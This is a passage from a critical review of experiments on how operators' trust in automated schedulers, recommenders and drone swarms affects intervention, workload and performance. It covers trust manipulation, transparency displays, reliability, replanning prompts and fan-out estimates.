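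The results for people who had read nothing are hard to reconcile with this account. In the eleventh minute they were just as slow as those who had read complaints, at 27.4 seconds, yet they rarely destroyed the wrong target. Utilization and self-rated workload also did not differ significantly between the groups. The complaints may still have made people worry about the scheduler, and this may have taken up attention without showing in the log. But the experiment can't distinguish that from frustration, or from a few careless people ending up in the same group.

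### The reference line and the delayed plot

The high line was meant to raise operators' expectations so that they would see a larger performance gap, trust the scheduler less and intervene more. Instead, people with the high line expected less of the system than people with the low line (5.36 against 5.73, p = 0.032) and thought it was performing worse (4.88 against 5.31, p = 0.034). The gap between expectation and perception therefore hardly changed. Trust, the number of interventions and the area covered also hardly changed.

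After each mission, however, people with the high line rated their confidence in their own performance 30 per cent lower (p < 0.001). In written comments, 79 per cent of them mentioned pressure or frustration, compared with 13 per cent of people with the low line. One wrote, "It made me feel bad about myself." Some said that they had tried to intervene more, but others felt that they could not control coverage because the scheduler did most of the searching. The line was the average of an unusually successful group, so most people could not keep up with it.

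In the pasteurizer plant, people decided whether to take over by comparing trust with self-confidence. If operators do the same here, a fall in self-confidence should make them intervene less. An operator who was unhappy with the scheduler but had also lost confidence in steering it might therefore behave much as before. Clare also suspects that lost confidence offset the intended effect, although he measured confidence only after each mission.

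People with the high line replied faster to two secondary tasks late in the mission. They took 12.1 seconds to answer a question in the seventeenth minute, compared with 18.7 seconds for people with the low line. They may have been concentrating harder, or have turned to the message window because the search was going badly. A fast reply usually indicates spare capacity, but here it could equally mean that the operator had given up on the main task.

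Despite random assignment, the people with the low line played video games significantly more often (p = 0.018), and frequent players rated both expected and perceived performance higher. This might account for some of the modest differences in those two ratings. It is less likely to explain the large fall in confidence, because many participants blamed the line for it in their own words.

The delay had little effect on ratings and no significant effect on coverage in Clare's analysis, but operators were less accurate at reclassifying targets when the plot was delayed. Four of the ten targets began as "unknown", and later messages revealed whether they were hostile or friendly. With the immediate plot, operators correctly reclassified 71.4 per cent of the unknown targets they had found, compared with 52.6 per cent with the delayed plot (p = 0.002).

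It isn't obvious why a delayed graph of area covered should make people worse at reading messages about targets, but the scenarios may explain it. Each person's two missions used different scenarios with different messages, and Clare gives this as his reason for not comparing reply times between the delayed and immediate conditions. If one scenario was always paired with the delayed graph, harder messages in that scenario could have caused the drop in accuracy.

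The coverage result is also less settled than its p-value alone would indicate. Operators covered 4.3 points more with the delay than without it, contrary to the prediction. Based on the published standard deviations, that difference is about 2.5 standard errors even if each person's two missions are treated as unrelated, and a simple comparison would normally find it significant. The published test adjusts for scores on a questionnaire about how people monitor their own thinking. This kind of adjustment can hide a difference between two missions by the same people, depending on how the analyst enters the scores. There is a similar mismatch in the percentage of time that vehicles tracked the targets they had found, which fell from 90.0 to 85.8 with the delay, although the test for an overall effect gives p = 0.968.

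Perhaps operators with the delayed plot searched more and so tracked less, although Clare found no significant difference in their actions. The delay was a weak manipulation, because operators could still see on the map where their vehicles had recently searched.

### The 10 per cent gain among video-game players

After finding no overall effect of the comments on coverage, Clare looked separately at people who often played video games. He did this partly because gaming was the only personal trait he examined that significantly predicted utilization, with frequent players less busy than others. He also wanted to check the uneven split between the two reference lines. He counted the 18 people who played at least once a week as gamers and the other 30 as non-gamers. Five of the gamers had read complaints, six had read praise and seven had read nothing.

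Gamers who had read complaints covered an average of 66.0 per cent of the area, compared with 59.6 per cent for gamers who had read praise (p = 0.086). The model had predicted 68.6 and 60.3 per cent for people in general, and Clare treats the gamers' results as support for the model.

Gamers who had read complaints reported lower trust than gamers who had read praise, replanned more often (p = 0.015) and created more search tasks (p = 0.036). They also seemed to spend less time on each replan (p = 0.082). Operators in the best missions of the reconnaissance study had behaved the same way. Utilization did not differ significantly between the two groups of gamers, so the extra interventions apparently took little time. Gamers averaged 381 mouse clicks per mission after complaints and 277 after praise. Non-gamers averaged 348 and 343, which suggests that the comments did not affect how active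 they were.

Clare offers two explanations for why only gamers responded. The first is that gamers tend to overtrust automation. People who played more often gave higher trust ratings, though the correlation was weak (0.216), and gamers began their missions with more trust than non-gamers before their trust fell to the same level. Praise may have encouraged them to accept the scheduler's plans without looking for problems, which researchers call automation bias, while complaints made them more wary. The second is that gamers have learned from games how to manipulate an automated system to get the result they want. The complaints may have prompted them to do this, whereas non-gamers had no such habit.

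Both ideas are plausible, but there are several reasons for caution. The comparison treats 22 missions by only 11 people as 22 separate cases. One person supplied a fifth of the data on gamers who read complaints. Neither group differed significantly from the gamers who had read nothing. Clare also reports a significant result (p = 0.046) among gamers who saw the low line, but that comparison has only eight missions on each side. His analysis covered at least nine personal traits, including gaming, age, sleep and television viewing, and dividing participants in so many ways gives a fair chance of finding a subgroup in which the prediction comes true.

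Across all participants, coverage was almost the same after complaints as after praise, so if gamers did better after complaints, non-gamers must have done worse. The published averages imply that non-gamers covered about 61.5 per cent after complaints and about 64 per cent after praise. This difference is small and could easily be chance, but it is in the opposite direction to the gamers'. The experiment therefore offers no reason to expect better overall coverage from giving complaints to every new operator.

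It is also doubtful that the complaints lowered gamers' trust. After the practice session, gamers who had read praise gave ratings 22.8 per cent higher than gamers who had read nothing, and 19.1 per cent higher than gamers who had read complaints. Gamers who had read complaints must therefore have started with slightly more trust than those who had read nothing. During the missions, their average rating was about 8 per cent lower than that of gamers who had read nothing, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.592). The difference in initial trust therefore came almost entirely from praise raising it. If the effect on coverage is real, the safer conclusion is that praise can make gamers too passive.

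There is also little evidence that gamers' extra trust harmed the search. How often people played games was not correlated with the area they covered (0.008, p = 0.938). If gamers normally overtrusted the scheduler enough to lose coverage, they should have covered less than other people, unless their speed with the interface made up for it.

Clare, Cummings and Repenning published the experiment in 2015 as *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. In the abstract, they report the 10 per cent gain and correctly say that it comes from a comparison between two groups of gamers. But they also attribute the gain to lowering gamers' initial trust, and conclude that changing trust "had a substantial impact on system performance". They don't mention the number of gamers, the p-value or that there was no difference across all 48 people. On its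 own, the abstract gives a much stronger impression than the thesis supports.

The Psychologist's *In search of the optimum level of trust between human and machine* (2015), a summary of the article for general readers, mentions that performance did not differ across the whole group. It also states that complaints lowered trust. Trust was lower with complaints than with praise, but not significantly lower than with no comments.

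### Early trust in the best and worst missions

Clare used the regular ratings to examine his hypothesis that the best performers reach an appropriate level of trust early in the mission. As in the reconnaissance study, he grouped the missions by area covered, then compared the 17 best, which averaged 75.6 per cent coverage, with the 15 worst, which averaged 49.6 per cent.

Operators' trust began fairly low and stayed there in the best missions, but in the worst it began higher and declined until the two groups no longer differed significantly. The change over time differed between the groups (p = 0.006), although their average trust did not (p = 0.304). Clare concludes that operators in the worst missions recognised the scheduler's limits too late to catch up.

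This fits his hypothesis, and some of the ratings came before most of the searching, which is an advantage over the reconnaissance study. The decline is harder to interpret, because it could be a consequence of a bad mission. Coverage accumulates through the mission and operators could watch it on the plot, so an operator who was falling behind had good reason to trust the scheduler less. Trust declined over time among the participants as a whole (p < 0.001), and the gap between what they expected and what they perceived grew to about 10 per cent. Afterwards, 42 per cent said that their trust had fallen and 17 per cent that it had risen. Several of those who lost trust mentioned tasks that the scheduler had failed to assign.

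The comments are a stronger test of the same idea, because they raised initial trust in people chosen at random, and those people did not cover less. As in the reconnaissance study, skill may explain the link. Operators who were more observant during practice may have both started with lower trust and searched better. If so, persuading a less observant operator to start with the same low trust would not make them search as well.

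Low initial trust may also go with a higher workload. Clare compared 15 non-gamers who began with high trust and four who began with low trust, and found that those with low trust were busier during the mission (p = 0.032). The four did not create significantly more search tasks, replan more often or take longer over each replan, and they covered about the same area. Their extra busy time may therefore have gone on work that everyone had to do, such as answering messages and identifying targets. They might have been slower at this work for reasons unrelated to trust, since a couple of slow typists in such a small group would be enough to produce the difference.

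### Telling operators how reliable the automation is

Earlier experiments with simpler tasks did change people's behaviour by changing what they heard or saw beforehand. Clare cites two, from 2002 and 2005, in which Dzindolet, Lacson and their colleagues presented an automated aid's record favourably or unfavourably. Participants might be told, for example, that the aid made about half as many errors as most people, or that it made about ten errors in 200 trials. The wording subtly affected how much they relied on the aid. In 2008, Rice and colleagues showed people positive or negative images of automation before a visual identification task. Those who saw positive images were faster and more accurate when using an aid that was always right.

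In these tasks the participant had one job and one aid. Accepting the aid's advice was a separate choice, so a small change in trust could change the decision. When the aid never made a mistake, more trust was also bound to help. An operator of several vehicles, by contrast, makes many overlapping decisions with a scheduler that is good at some things and poor at others. Trusting the scheduler in general does little to help the operator decide whether to add a search task in the south-west corner.

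More specific information, such as the accuracy of each robot, might be more useful. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes an experiment in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones. The drones flew to targets by themselves, and an automatic recognition system labelled each target as enemy or friendly. The student could accept the label or first look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students, the labels from all four drones were always correct, while for others, one of the four drones was correct only 70 per cent of the time. Some students in each group learned each drone's accuracy in advance and received feedback after each response.

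Students who had the faulty drone but did not know the accuracy rates trusted all four drones about equally and checked their photographs about equally often. Shaw calls this system-wide trust, because people judge the whole group instead of each machine on its own record. Students who knew the rates gave the faulty drone a lower trust rating, much closer to its actual reliability. Yet they identified targets only slightly more accurately than uninformed students with the same drones, and Shaw concludes that better-calibrated trust did not improve performance.

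The ratings may again overstate the change in attitude, because a student who has just been told that a drone is right 70 per cent of the time may only be repeating that information by rating it lower. Shaw also combined the advance information with feedback during the task, so we can't tell which mattered. The photographs would be a better test, because an informed student should check the faulty drone often and leave the other three alone. Shaw doesn't report separately how informed students divided their checks.

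## Experiments that varied the robots' reliability and explanations

Clare's scheduler never changed, so he could test whether other people's opinions change an operator's trust, but not whether that trust is well calibrated. Well-calibrated trust should rise and fall with the automation's performance, so experimenters can test calibration more directly by making the automation better or worse.

But as in the pasteurizer experiments, worse automation also gives operators good reason to intervene, regardless of how much they trust it. Researchers therefore often have the automation make recommendations, and count how often operators accept good ones and how often they reject bad ones. An operator who rejects more of both has become more suspicious, while one who accepts more good recommendations and rejects more bad ones has become better at telling them apart. In most of these experiments,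 intervening therefore means overruling a recommended plan rather than taking over a moving robot.

### Route advice that changed from good to poor

In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) changed the quality of advice during missions without telling the operators. Twenty-eight people used drones to search a simulated city for 20 tornado survivors and deliver supplies to them. Each person completed four 12-minute missions, two with four drones and two with eight. Operators set routes by placing points on a map. The system also suggested routes, which alternated between good and poor every three minutes. A good suggestion sent a drone to a survivor who needed the supplies it carried. A poor one might cross a smoke-filled no-fly zone or leave the search area.

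Operators were prompted every 30 seconds to rate their trust in the suggestions from 1 to 5. They could look at a suggested route before deciding, or accept or reject the suggestion unread. Hartzler and colleagues treat unread acceptance as a sign of high trust and unread rejection as a sign of very low trust. How operators responded was significantly related to their latest trust rating (p < 0.001), and unread acceptance was more common at higher ratings. However, operators looked at the routes 81 per cent of the time and accepted suggestions unread only 23 times in the experiment. The test also treated the 749 responses as independent, although they came from only 28 people.

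After looking at a route, operators accepted good suggestions almost three times as often as poor ones, but were only marginally more likely to reject the poor ones (p = 0.058). Only 15 of the 28 operators reported noticing that the quality varied. The others also accepted good suggestions more often than poor ones, so operators can judge individual plans sensibly without recognising a pattern in them.

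Early advice seemed to have a lasting effect on trust. Average trust in the first three minutes was 2.98 when the advice was good and 2.66 when it was poor, and operators who began with poor advice rejected more of the good advice that followed. This looks like trust inertia, but timing may explain part of it. Good advice came in the first and third quarters of some missions and the second and fourth quarters of others, and a delivery route may be more useful at some stages than at others.

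The order of good and poor advice had no significant effect on the number of survivors found, the supplies delivered or workload on the NASA-TLX. Hartzler and colleagues also found no meaningful correlation between trust and performance. But every mission contained six minutes of each kind of advice, so comparing missions could show only the effect of the order, not the value of good advice. Even good suggestions could cause delays, because the system planned each route from the drone's position when it made the suggestion, and a drone that had since moved on had to fly back before starting the route.

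### Whether explanations help operators reject bad plans

An operator who sees only a recommendation can judge it by little except the automation's past performance. Transparency means showing the operator more of the basis for the recommendation. A widely used scheme has three levels: the automation's goals and proposed actions, the reasoning behind them, and the predicted outcomes and their uncertainty.

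Much of the recent evidence comes from one group at the University of Western Australia, using one task. Participants see two unmanned vehicles on a map and choose one for a mission. The better choice depends on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle, and on the weight given to each. It also depends on conditions along the route, such as thunderstorms. An automated aid, the Recommender, proposes one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. When it errs, it has left out a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect. The fullest display shows which conditions the Recommender included and how much it added or subtracted for each, so participants can compare its figures with the map.

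*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six of the group's experiments, two of them new. On average, fuller explanations led participants to accept more good plans, decide faster, and report less workload and more trust. They did not make participants significantly better at rejecting bad plans.

The group uses signal detection theory to separate better judgement from a greater tendency to agree. If H is the share of good plans that a participant accepts and F is the share of bad plans that the same participant accepts, then

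d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve. A higher d′ means the participant is better at telling good plans from bad ones, and a lower c means the participant is more willing to accept any plan.

Suppose one operator accepts 95 per cent of good plans and 35 per cent of bad ones, while another accepts 80 per cent of good plans and 12 per cent of bad ones. Both have a d′ of about 2.0, but c is −0.63 for the first and +0.17 for the second. If 80 per cent of the plans are good, the first operator decides correctly 89 times in 100 and the second about 82 times. But the first accepts seven bad plans in every 100 missions, compared with about two for the second. If a bad plan wastes only some fuel, the first operator is better, but if it could destroy a vehicle, the second may be.

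In the pooled results, fuller explanations improved d′ and made participants more inclined to agree. The improvement in d′ came from participants accepting more good plans. In the first of the two new experiments, only the inclination to agree changed significantly, with c falling from −0.30 to −0.48.

Three other experiments used different levels of reliability. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested 193 people on the vehicle-choice task (*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, 2023). Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested 131 (*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 2024). Mercado and colleagues asked people to command a mixed team of vehicles with an aid that offered a first and a second choice of plan (*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, 2016).

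| Experiment | Advice correct | Effect of fuller explanations on decisions | Effect on workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), first | 80% | More good plans accepted, no significant change for bad plans | Not compared |
| Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), second | 80% | More good plans accepted, no significant change for bad plans | No significant difference |
| Gegoff and colleagues (2023) | 65% or 90% | More good plans accepted, no significant change for bad plans | Lower |
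| Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) | 75% | More accurate overall | Lower |
| Mercado and colleagues (2016) | 62.5% | Better overall | No increase |

The experiments in the first four rows used the same task and came from the same laboratory, so they provide little evidence about whether the benefit would appear elsewhere. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which fuller explanations made people worse at distinguishing good advice from bad and less likely to reject bad advice.

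Gegoff and colleagues varied both reliability and explanation, and tested each combination on a separate group. When the display left out how the Recommender reached its scores, people with the less reliable aid scored worse on good plans. With the full display, reliability made no significant difference. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that explanations prevented disuse of the less reliable aid.

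However, the scoring was unusually strict. Participants had to accept the good plan and also judge correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate, so someone who accepted the plan but wrongly thought one of the numbers was false was counted as failing. The lower score may therefore partly reflect trouble judging the information rather than a refusal to use good advice.

Participants with the full display rejected 65 per cent of bad plans when the aid was 90 per cent reliable and 76 per cent when it was 65 per cent reliable. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people given a reliable aid didn't examine the explanations closely. That is plausible, but people with the reliable aid and the less detailed display rejected a similar share, 67 per cent. Each person with the reliable aid also saw at most 12 bad plans in 120 missions. It's safer to conclude that people accepted about a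 third of a reliable aid's bad plans with either display.

The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of actual reliability. The instructions described the weaker aid as "only reasonably reliable automation" and the stronger one as "highly reliable", and participants received feedback after every mission. Their trust could have depended on the description, the aid's performance or both.

Explanations may help people reject bad plans only when people have independent information to check the plans against. Without it, an explanation might only make a bad plan look carefully thought out. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the aid's errors arose from outside information, such as the commander's intent, which the operator could compare with the plan. However, there were only three bad plans at each level of explanation, very few for measuring how often each person rejected them. In another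 set of experiments, people with more information about the environment rejected more of an automated agent's recommendations, regardless of how much of its reasoning they could see.

Information about uncertainty has been less useful. Chen, Barnes and colleagues found that adding it to an interface did not raise trust any further (*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, 2017). In their 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues showed half the participants whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each plan. When the label was "somewhat", people rejected more bad plans but also accepted fewer good ones, and the labels gave no overall benefit.

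Letting people decide when to see an explanation did not help either. In the two 2025 experiments, participants chose the fuller display on only 39 and 43 per cent of missions, although it appeared immediately and carried no penalty. They chose it more often when they thought a mission was difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Tatasciore and colleagues found no gain in accuracy over a fixed display, and in the first experiment having to choose seemed to add workload.

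The lower workload in some of these experiments may not carry over to live supervision. Gegoff and colleagues' participants took an average of 13.5 seconds to make a correct decision with the full display and 18.0 seconds with the less detailed one. Even at the faster speed, checking one plan for each of 24 robots would take more than five minutes. The participants also had no moving vehicles to watch while they read. However, they were novices, and in the second 2025 experiment the fuller display's advantage appeared in the last block of missions but not in the first. Experienced operators might therefore gain more from explanations than these averages suggest.

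### Misses, false alarms and aid that adapts

A single reliability figure also doesn't show what kind of mistake the automation makes. Two alarms can both be right 80 per cent of the time, even if most of the first alarm's errors are missed problems and most of the second's are false alarms.

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, studied how missed alerts and false alarms affected people who flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and monitoring its systems. Misses led operators to check the systems themselves, because the absence of an alert no longer meant that nothing was wrong. This took attention from their other tasks. False alarms made them slower to respond to alerts, or more inclined to dismiss them. Misses would probably add more work for a supervisor of several robots than for a pilot of one, since there are more systems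 to check.

Chen and Barnes (2012), in *Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested an aid called RoboLeader, which recommended route changes for a team of simulated ground robots. In different conditions, it was 60 or 90 per cent reliable, and its errors were mainly misses or mainly false alarms. The type of error affected tasks that required operators to scan the display, including finding targets and editing routes. Attentional control, the ability to focus and shift attention at will, affected how well operators managed all their tasks together.

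In an earlier simulation, Chen and Terrence (2009) had each participant work as both gunner and robot operator. False alarms did more harm to people who reported high attentional control, and misses to those who reported low control. One explanation is that people who find it hard to divide their attention rely on the alerts and check less for themselves, so a missed alert harms them more. Averaging across all participants could hide both effects.

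De Visser and Parasuraman (2011), in *Adaptive Aiding of Human-Robot Teaming*, simulated reconnaissance with air and ground vehicles and an automatic system for recognising targets. In their first experiment, the system had low, medium or high reliability, and people and automation together outperformed either alone. In the second, missions had no aid, constant aid or adaptive aid, which depended on the task load. Operators reported lower workload, more trust and more self-confidence with the adaptive aid.

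This combination makes it hard to predict how often operators would intervene. In Gao and Lee's relation P = T − SC, preference for automation (P) is trust (T) minus self-confidence (SC), so equal rises in trust and self-confidence leave it unchanged. Operators could therefore trust the adaptive aid more and still overrule it just as often. Their trust may also have risen because help came when they needed it, even if the advice was no more accurate.

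### Judging a swarm by how it looks

Robots in a swarm coordinate by responding to their nearest neighbours, so the operator sees a group moving and may not notice that one robot has failed. *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms* compares manual, shared and fully autonomous control of a swarm searching for targets. People tended to base their decisions on the swarm's physical characteristics because they couldn't see clearly how well it was performing. An orderly swarm moving over empty ground might therefore seem more trustworthy than a scattered one that finds more targets.

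Without accuracy figures, Shaw's students likewise trusted all four drones about equally when one was faulty. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* reports an online experiment that varied the amount of failure within a swarm. People were less willing to rely on a swarm with more failures, after allowing for the number of targets it found. An earlier experiment had found no significant effect of failing robots on perceived trustworthiness, intended reliance or actual reliance. There, people who considered the swarm more trustworthy intended to rely on it more, but did not measurably rely on it more.

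It isn't clear that operators should trust a swarm less when some robots fail but it finds just as many targets. They might be overreacting to a visible fault that doesn't matter. But the swarm has fewer robots to spare if more fail, so relying on it less could be sensible. To tell which is right, researchers would need to measure the swarm's later performance as well as its performance so far.

### Messages meant to correct trust

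Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021), in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, tested short messages meant to correct trust directly in an online search game with one robot. After each of ten rounds, the player decided whether to add the robot's finds to the team's score before seeing what they were. The researchers measured intervention by whether players discarded the finds, and did not measure workload.

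In one version, the robot gained points in every round, but after the third round players received a message warning that it would not identify targets accurately in the next round. The number of players who accepted its finds apparently fell from 23 to 13. In another version, the robot lost points in every round, and players received a message with an apology and a promise of improvement. The number who accepted its finds then rose from 10 to 18. Players began to ignore the messages after about two rounds.

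Perkins and colleagues call these messages "trust calibration cues", but both were misleading. Players who believed the warning gave up a round worth 300 points, and those who believed the promise accepted a loss of 100. The messages changed reliance in the intended direction but made it less well calibrated. These results are preliminary, from small groups of different sizes, with no significance tests. An accurate message might help, but only if the robot can detect that it is likely to fail.

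*Facilitating operator interaction with quality of surveillance multi-robot systems*, a dissertation on supervising several drones, tested less direct cues in the environment that let operators experience the reasons for the drones' actions. The cues appeared to raise trust and lower workload without harming performance. These effects would be useful if operators had been intervening needlessly, but higher trust with unchanged performance doesn't show that trust became better calibrated.

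### Whether trust predicts intervention

One experiment tested directly whether trust carries the effect of reliability on reliance. Thirty-two people supervised a simulated swarm of drones that recommended whether or not to collect each possible target. The experimenters varied the reliability of these recommendations, and used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect passed through trust. In simplified form, the analysis fits two equations:

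T = aR + error

A = c′R + bT + error

R is the swarm's reliability, T is the operator's trust and A is how often the operator accepts the swarm's recommendations. The product ab is the part of reliability's effect on acceptance that occurs through trust, and c′ is the rest. Suppose better reliability increases acceptance by 12 percentage points and trust by one point on the rating scale. If each point of trust goes with eight percentage points more acceptance at the same reliability, ab is eight percentage points and c′ is four.

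In the experiment, higher reliability made people accept more correct recommendations but reject fewer incorrect ones, with no significant effect on response time. Reliability had a significant indirect effect on reliance through trust. The researchers concluded that trust helps to predict reliance and isn't merely a by-product of using the swarm.

The weakness is in b, the link from trust to acceptance, because the experimenters set the reliability but not the trust. An operator who is good at spotting errors may trust the swarm less and reject more of its advice, even if trust has no effect on the decision. Low self-confidence could lead someone both to trust the swarm and to accept its advice. Trust predicts acceptance beyond what reliability alone predicts, but the analysis can't show that raising an operator's trust would change whether they accept the advice.

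The source of the trust also seems to matter. In *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) had 32 people supervise a swarm with different levels of reliability and explanation (transparency). Gegoff and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment, in which the swarm was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. Trust based on either reliability or transparency went with more reliance and faster responses. But people rejected fewer bad recommendations when their trust came from reliability, and more when it came from transparency. Two operators with the same trust rating could therefore differ in whether they intervene when they should.

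The vehicle-choice experiments give less support to the benefit of transparency-based trust, since fuller explanations did not lead people to reject significantly more bad plans. The two findings could both be true, because Hussein and colleagues report a correlation with trust, while the vehicle-choice result is an average difference between displays. People who understood the explanations might have gained trust and also caught more errors, while others did neither.

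Changes in trust also did not match changes in behaviour in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment. The more reliable aid raised average trust from 2.30 to 3.14 on a five-point scale, but did not significantly change how often people rejected bad plans overall. Fuller explanations changed how well and how quickly people used the advice, but had no significant effect on trust. The comments in Clare's study had likewise raised trust in an unchanged scheduler without measurably changing how people used it.

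The results therefore differ partly with study design. When researchers vary reliability and measure trust throughout, trust tends to predict what operators do. Hartzler and colleagues' repeated ratings fit this pattern, as does a swarm simulation in which operators changed the level of autonomy when their trust was low. Behaviour changes much less when researchers alter trust without changing the automation. Trust ratings may partly reflect what operators have already noticed about the automation, so they could help predict interventions even if trust itself had little effect.

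Task difficulty and self-confidence remain rival explanations. Tatasciore and colleagues' participants asked for more explanation on missions they found difficult, so difficulty can make people check more without any loss of trust. Gegoff and colleagues did not test experienced participants without the aid, so they could not compare the aid with what people could do alone. Hartzler and colleagues propose measuring self-confidence in future work. A stronger experiment would separately vary the robots' reliability and what operators are told about it, and would ask operators how confident they are of doing each task by hand. It could then compare operators who face the same robots, the same difficulty and the same manual alternative, but differ in trust because of what they were told.

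## Experiments on replanning, the number of robots and workload

Checking a recommended plan takes an operator several seconds, whether or not they accept it. The system creates some of this work, for example by requesting approval or reporting that a robot has reached its goal. Operators add more when they distrust the current plan and request a new one early. Logs of busy time don't distinguish the two kinds of work, and both take attention that another robot may need. Designers can reduce the first kind by having the system send fewer prompts, but early requests for new plans will probably continue until the plans improve or operators come to trust them.

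### Prompts to consider a new plan

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, varied how often a scheduler prompted operators to consider a new plan. They used OPS-USERS, the simulator in which Clare later tried to change operators' trust. Cummings, How and colleagues describe the same experiment in more detail in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*. Thirty-one people each supervised four vehicles in three ten-minute sessions, with prompts every 30 seconds in one session, every 45 in another and every 120 in another. At each prompt, a button turned green and a sound played. Operators could also replan at any other time, and the vehicles kept to the last approved plan until the operator approved another.

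Cummings and colleagues report that more frequent prompts to replan raised workload and led to poorer performance. Participants were instructed to replan when prompted, but only nine of the 31 consistently did so. The researchers called these nine "consenters". The other 22 ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time. Consenters performed significantly better than the rest, though they still changed the scheduler's proposed plan about 30 per cent of the time. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly at their own pace increased their own workload and used the vehicles less effectively.

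The evidence that the 22 performed poorly because they distrusted the scheduler is indirect. Poor performance was associated with negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft in general, which is not the same as distrust of this scheduler. Consenters also played more video games than average, so they may have been quicker with the interface. The experiment did not assign people at random to follow the prompts, so the poor performance may have come first. An operator whose search was already going badly might have pressed the button repeatedly in the hope of a better plan.

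Cummings and colleagues report utilization only for the nine consenters. It averaged 44 per cent and did not differ significantly between the three intervals (p = 0.080). They seem to have analysed the nine people's 27 sessions as if they came from different people, so the test might have missed a difference.

The researchers estimated what the consenters added by having another person play a perfectly obedient operator for 27 sessions. This person opened every new plan when prompted, accepted it unchanged, usually within half a second, and never created a search task. The consenters' vehicles covered up to 30 per cent more area and found up to 50 per cent more targets than the obedient operator's. The gain in area was significant with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds but not every 120 seconds (p = 0.411). Consenters did not measurably improve the tracking of targets already found or the number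 of hostile targets destroyed.

These figures overstate the human value added by an ordinary operator, because they leave out the 22 people who performed worse. In Clare's later experiment, which included everyone, the relative gain in coverage was only about 12 per cent. The missions differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the smaller gain is probably a better guide to what an ordinary operator would achieve.

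The obedient operator's results also complicate the claim that frequent replanning hurts performance by overloading people. This person had almost nothing to do, yet the vehicles still covered less area when the prompts came more often. Cummings and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between plans give the vehicles more time to search, because they search when they have no other task and new tracking tasks wait until the operator approves the next plan. The effect of the interval on area was not significant in the overall test (p = 0.171), so the pattern is uncertain. But if it is real, rapid replanning would have reduced coverage even if the extra work had never tired or distracted the operators.

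### Letting operators set the rate

Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, added a dial to the same simulator. Twenty-nine people completed three 15-minute sessions, which began with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Participants could then use the dial to set any interval from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. Sixteen had used the simulator in an earlier experiment, and the other 13 practiced with it on the day.

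Operators changed the setting in 54 of the 87 sessions. They were most likely to do so when the session began with the longest interval, and the researchers suggest that waiting two minutes for a prompt may have bored them. The starting value still strongly influenced the intervals they chose.

| | Started at 30 s | Started at 45 s | Started at 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who never changed the interval | 12 of 29 | 13 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
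| Average interval over the session | 65 s | 70 s | 102 s |
| Median of the same | 30 s | 45 s | 93 s |

The medians show that a typical operator who started with frequent prompts kept the interval at or near its starting value. A few chose much longer intervals, which raised the averages considerably.

The starting interval did not significantly affect how often operators actually replanned on average (p = 0.466), but it did affect how much they differed from one another. When the interval started at 30 seconds, nearly all operators replanned often, whereas when it started at 120 seconds, some replanned often and others seldom. Designers who want to know how often operators replan therefore have to count the replans rather than rely on the prompts.

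Utilization did not differ significantly between the starting intervals either (p = 0.318), nor did operators' own ratings of workload. Clare and colleagues conclude that the dial let people keep their workload steady, since a shorter fixed interval had raised workload in the 2010 experiment. This is plausible, but the study had no group without a dial, and in 33 sessions nobody touched it. The two experiments also differed in session length and participants' experience.

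Performance did depend on the starting interval. Operators found the fewest targets, and tracked them for the least time, in sessions that started with a 30-second interval (p < 0.001 for both). They destroyed the most hostile targets in sessions that started at 45 seconds. It is unclear why, because workload and the average rate of replanning were about the same at all three starting intervals. The flashing button and the sound might have distracted operators even when they didn't respond. The scenarios might also have been responsible. Each session used a different one, and if each scenario was always paired with the same starting interval, a small difference in difficulty could have produced the result. So it isn't clear from either experiment that frequent prompts harmed performance by increasing workload.

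### How many robots one operator can serve

Prompts for a schedule arrive at a rate that designers can set. Requests from individual robots depend on how many robots there are and how long each can manage alone. Researchers combine these in an estimate of fan-out, the number of robots that one operator can supervise effectively. It needs two times:

- Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention.
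- Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to understand the robot's situation, decide what it should do and give the instruction.

Each robot repeats a cycle that lasts NT + IT and takes up IT of the operator's time. The number of robots that fit into the operator's time is therefore the length of the cycle divided by the interaction time:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

If a robot can work alone for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, fan-out is 100/20 + 1 = 6. While one robot runs for 100 seconds, the operator serves five others for 20 seconds each and returns just as the first one needs help. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) attribute this formula to Olsen and Goodrich. Olsen and Wood (2004) had estimated fan-out more simply, by giving an operator plenty of robots and counting how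 many were active on average.

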